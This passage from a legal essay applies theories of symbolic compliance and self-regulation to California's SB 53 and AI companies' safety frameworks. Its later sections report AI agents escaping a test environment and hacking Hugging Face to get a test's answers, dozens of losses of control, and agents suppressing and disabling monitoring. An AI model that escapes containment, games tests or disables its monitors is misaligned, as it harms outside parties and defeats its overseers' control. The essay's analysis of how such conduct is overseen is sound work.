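In *Political Economy and Working Law*, part of a 2019 *Law & Social Inquiry* symposium on Edelman's book, Robin Stryker argued that managerialisation does not always harm equality at work. She thinks it typically does, because it reinforces the logics of market capitalism and liberal legality, which also block reforms that would counter judges' deference. Stryker thus accepts most of Edelman's diagnosis but leaves open whether managers could recast a legal aim and still advance it. Goals and timetables may be an example, since setting a target and holding someone to it is an ordinary management technique.

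Catherine Albiston, who had worked on the 2011 study, asked in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, how power affects which symbols of compliance become standard, and whether legal reforms can limit endogeneity. The 2006 findings suggest part of an answer to the first question. The contractors' agreements set a result that an outsider could check, and the contractor had to account for it. Dobbin makes a similar point about the 1970s, when the federal government set standards for its contractors and enforced them, until, he writes, Reagan "gutted that system".

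Krawiec extended the theory to financial regulation in *Let’s Talk* (2019). She took from Edelman three conditions that contribute to symbolic compliance and legal endogeneity, and argued that all of them are especially prominent in finance:

- **The law is ambiguous**, so somebody has to decide what it requires.
- **There are no clear outcome measures**, so a court or regulator cannot easily tell whether a firm has achieved the law's aim.
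- **Legal intermediaries** stand between the law and the firm, and they have their own interests in how the firm reads it.

Scholars of finance already knew that banks lobby legislators before a law passes. Krawiec argued that banks and their advisers can also shape a law after it passes, by how they interpret it and put it into practice.

Sulphur pollution shows why the second condition matters. An agency that can measure the tons leaving a chimney has little reason to care whether the plant has a sulphur policy. It is much harder to measure whether a bank manages its risks well, because a badly run bank may look healthy for years.

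In discrimination law, however, the courts were partly responsible for the missing measure. Dobbin complains that a company can promote men at twice the rate of women and still satisfy a judge with diversity training and annual performance ratings. Promotion rates are a measurable outcome, and judges could give them more weight under a disparate impact standard than when the employee has to prove intent. Unequal rates do not prove discrimination on their own, since the candidates may differ in other ways, but they are a reason to look more closely at how the company promotes people.

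According to Dobbin, other researchers have used the theory to study insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. He also applies it to the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and corporations proposed new ethics codes, which regulators endorsed. The corporations then left the codes to consultants, who produced standard guidelines "with no teeth".

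Advance approval under enforced self-regulation may not stop firms' own idea of compliance from becoming the law. The regulators who endorsed the ethics codes did not prevent the consultants' version from becoming standard. Dobbin describes regulators, legislators and judges accepting managers' inventions as evidence of compliance. An agency could do the same if it learns what good rules look like mainly from the firms that submit them. It could judge those rules better by comparing them with results it had measured itself.

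## What do these critiques imply for AI firms that write their own safety rules?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to follow safety rules that they write themselves. Each developer sets out these rules in a frontier safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The works by Baldwin and Black, Krawiec, and Edelman described above are not about AI, so applying them to these companies is an inference from other industries.

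### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

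When a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. The company must review its framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with no exception for good faith. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

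No official has to approve the framework, so SB 53 lacks a step that Ayres and Braithwaite required. It also differs from their scheme in other ways:

| | Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The firm | The firm |
| Who approves them | A government agency | Nobody |
| Minimum standard | The legislature sets one | A list of subjects to cover |
| Insiders who find a breach | The compliance director must tell the agency if management overrules the compliance group | Staff who handle serious risks may report it, and the firm may not retaliate |
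| Public interest groups | May comment on the rules and, under tripartism, sue | May report incidents, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties |
| Heaviest sanction | Loss of licence | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 sets no level of safety that the rules must reach, so a company could apparently comply by writing undemanding rules and following them.

The penalty is also small. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a judge can base a firm's fine on the profit it made from its crime. SB 53 instead caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered. Suppose following its framework would delay a release and cost a company $20 million. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would save money by breaking the framework unless the Attorney General could prove at least 20 separate violations. Bad publicity would add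 to the cost, but the penalty alone might not deter the company.

California's legislature took the idea of a safety framework from the AI industry. In SB 53 it found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and that some of them were not reporting enough. Employers' grievance procedures took decades to enter the law, but the legislature made frameworks compulsory within a few years of AI companies inventing them. Frameworks may be a good idea, but a company can satisfy SB 53 without showing that its framework makes its models safer.

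### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating for models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of test: hacking competitions, attacks on flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model deserved the rating but could not rule it out, so as a precaution it applied its safeguards against people who might use the model for attacks.

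The dispute was about other safeguards required by OpenAI's framework, against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that the High rating made these safeguards compulsory and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53.

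OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and that the extra safeguards were required only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The model had not shown such autonomy on those tests, and OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

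Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the newer model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

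Krawiec's account of incomplete laws fits this dispute well, because the rule left a question open and the company answered it in the way that suited its release. The three conditions she took from Edelman are present too: the rule was unclear, nobody could measure autonomy directly, and the experts who interpreted the results worked for the company. But Congress wrote the ambiguous law in Edelman's case, whereas this company wrote the rule itself, interpreted it, and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. A company might even change what its framework requires by announcing an interpretation, because SB 53 does not define the "material modification" that companies must publish and justify.

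OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, but it did not apply the autonomy safeguards even though it could not measure autonomy definitively. The results may justify the difference, since the model passed every cyber threshold and, by OpenAI's account, did not show autonomy on the proxies. An outsider could not judge this without knowing how good the proxies were.

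Other parts of the dispute fit the critiques less well. No court had ruled on OpenAI's reading when the dispute became public, let alone deferred to it as Edelman describes. Employees and their lawyers often accepted employers' procedures, but outsiders challenged OpenAI within days, which they could do because the framework was public.

The dispute also doesn't prove cosmetic compliance. OpenAI tested the model, gave it a rating that created obligations, and applied some safeguards as a result. OpenAI may also be reading the framework as it was intended. A critic would need evidence that the framework doesn't make OpenAI's conduct any safer to call it cosmetic.

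If a similar case reaches court, a judge will have to interpret a technical document that the defendant wrote and knows best. The good-faith exception might protect a company's statement that it had complied, but it would not settle whether the company had broken its framework. Krawiec's work suggests that a judge might then look to how other developers interpret their own frameworks.

### When a company changes its rules

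A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. By April 2026, Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new model releases, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Anthropic said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release.

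SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification, which nobody has to accept. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, an agency could have refused to approve the weaker rule. Anthropic's reason also supports Baldwin and Black's point that competition can influence a firm more than its regulator does.

Making safety promises legally enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, but under SB 53 it also risks a penalty, and it can reduce that risk by writing a vaguer or weaker framework. Anthropic attributed its revision to competition, not SB 53, so the revision isn't evidence that this has happened.

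Thomas wants an industry body to write binding rules for all the leading developers and a federal agency to approve them, as with American securities dealers. This would restore the approval step and stop one company from gaining an advantage by weakening its own rules. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, it would be closer to coregulation than to enforced self-regulation. Thomas accepts that the industry might capture such a body but argues that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying. A formal process would at least give the government and outside groups a recognised role.

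### Did the industry capture the law?

Technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law has no such requirement. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. They removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure rules as well. The two analyses don't establish which changes resulted from lobbying.

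OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

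Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might both be necessary as models become more capable and create a "moat" around established companies by raising costs for smaller rivals. In 2025 OpenAI had itself warned Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often could not.

The moat argument, that regulation protects large firms from smaller competitors, is weak as long as the framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Thomas also argues that computing for leading models already costs billions of dollars, so compliance adds little to the barrier to entry. The moat argument would be stronger if California extended the new duties to smaller developers.

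Capture depends on whom the regulator ends up serving, so a company's request for regulation is not in itself capture. Edelman's theory raises a different concern, that California could copy into law the safeguards OpenAI was already strengthening when it asked for regulation. One company's practice would then become the standard for its competitors, even if everyone involved sincerely wanted safer models. California would need its own evidence that the safeguards work.

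### Eighty incidents and a lawsuit

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days in July 2026. It involved about 700 AI agents, according to California's complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury. The other reportable incidents involve similar injuries, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Baldwin and Black's warning about acting too late applies here because the state may never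 receive a report of a near miss, when it could still prevent a disaster.

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

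Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces only a financial penalty. California's older laws therefore give the state stronger sanctions than its AI safety law does.

They also make the state less dependent on the company's own rules. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, whose makers must not build or test dangerous products without proper safeguards. A company cannot escape that duty by writing a weak framework. The deception claim, by contrast, depends on what OpenAI told the public.

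Bonta's claims remain allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

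According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. California depends on the company it regulates for the count, much as Defra depended on its fishermen.

The company's own count of agent escapes may also be too low. OpenAI said it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta noted in the lawsuit. Unlike a fisherman who under-reports his catch, an AI company may not know the true number, so even an honest compliance group could give the state the wrong one.

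### Trust but verify

The case for California's approach in SB 53 starts from uncertainty about which rules will work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, warns that governments may lock in ineffective rules if they regulate early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. It argues that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state should let them design their own risk management and require them to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Later laws can use what the state learns, and New York and Illinois have already drawn on SB 53 for similar frameworks.

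This is a serious answer to Baldwin and Black, who wanted regulators to keep assessing and modifying their own methods. An agency that approved frameworks in 2026 might have approved the wrong things, and companies could have cited its approval in their defence. Disclosure has already been useful, because The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, and SB 53 made a breach of that framework punishable.

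But SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than to provide for checking. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports written by developers and receives summaries of developers' own assessments. The statute gives it no inspectors to test the models. The Attorney General can use subpoenas, as he did in the OpenAI investigation, but he says the company answered with little more than public information and redacted messages. If he is right, the state had trouble verifying even after a serious incident, when it knew what to look for.

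Ziosi and her co-writers do not think SB 53 is enough. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Few people can do this work, and companies compete for them. Since contributing to the report, one of the writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't discredit the report, but Grabosky and Braithwaite's Australian findings are a reason to watch how close the ties between the regulator's staff and the industry's become.

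Outside auditors could supply some of the missing checks. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six AI companies had promised the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. A company can meet that deadline by hiring people, and if all six do so, having a team will not distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Stronger evidence of care would be a team or an auditor causing a company to give up something it valued. OpenAI has said that it paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, until it could put stronger security controls in place, and that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety arrangements that existed only for show would be unlikely to delay valuable research, although this is OpenAI's own account and the pause came after the Hugging Face attack had become public.
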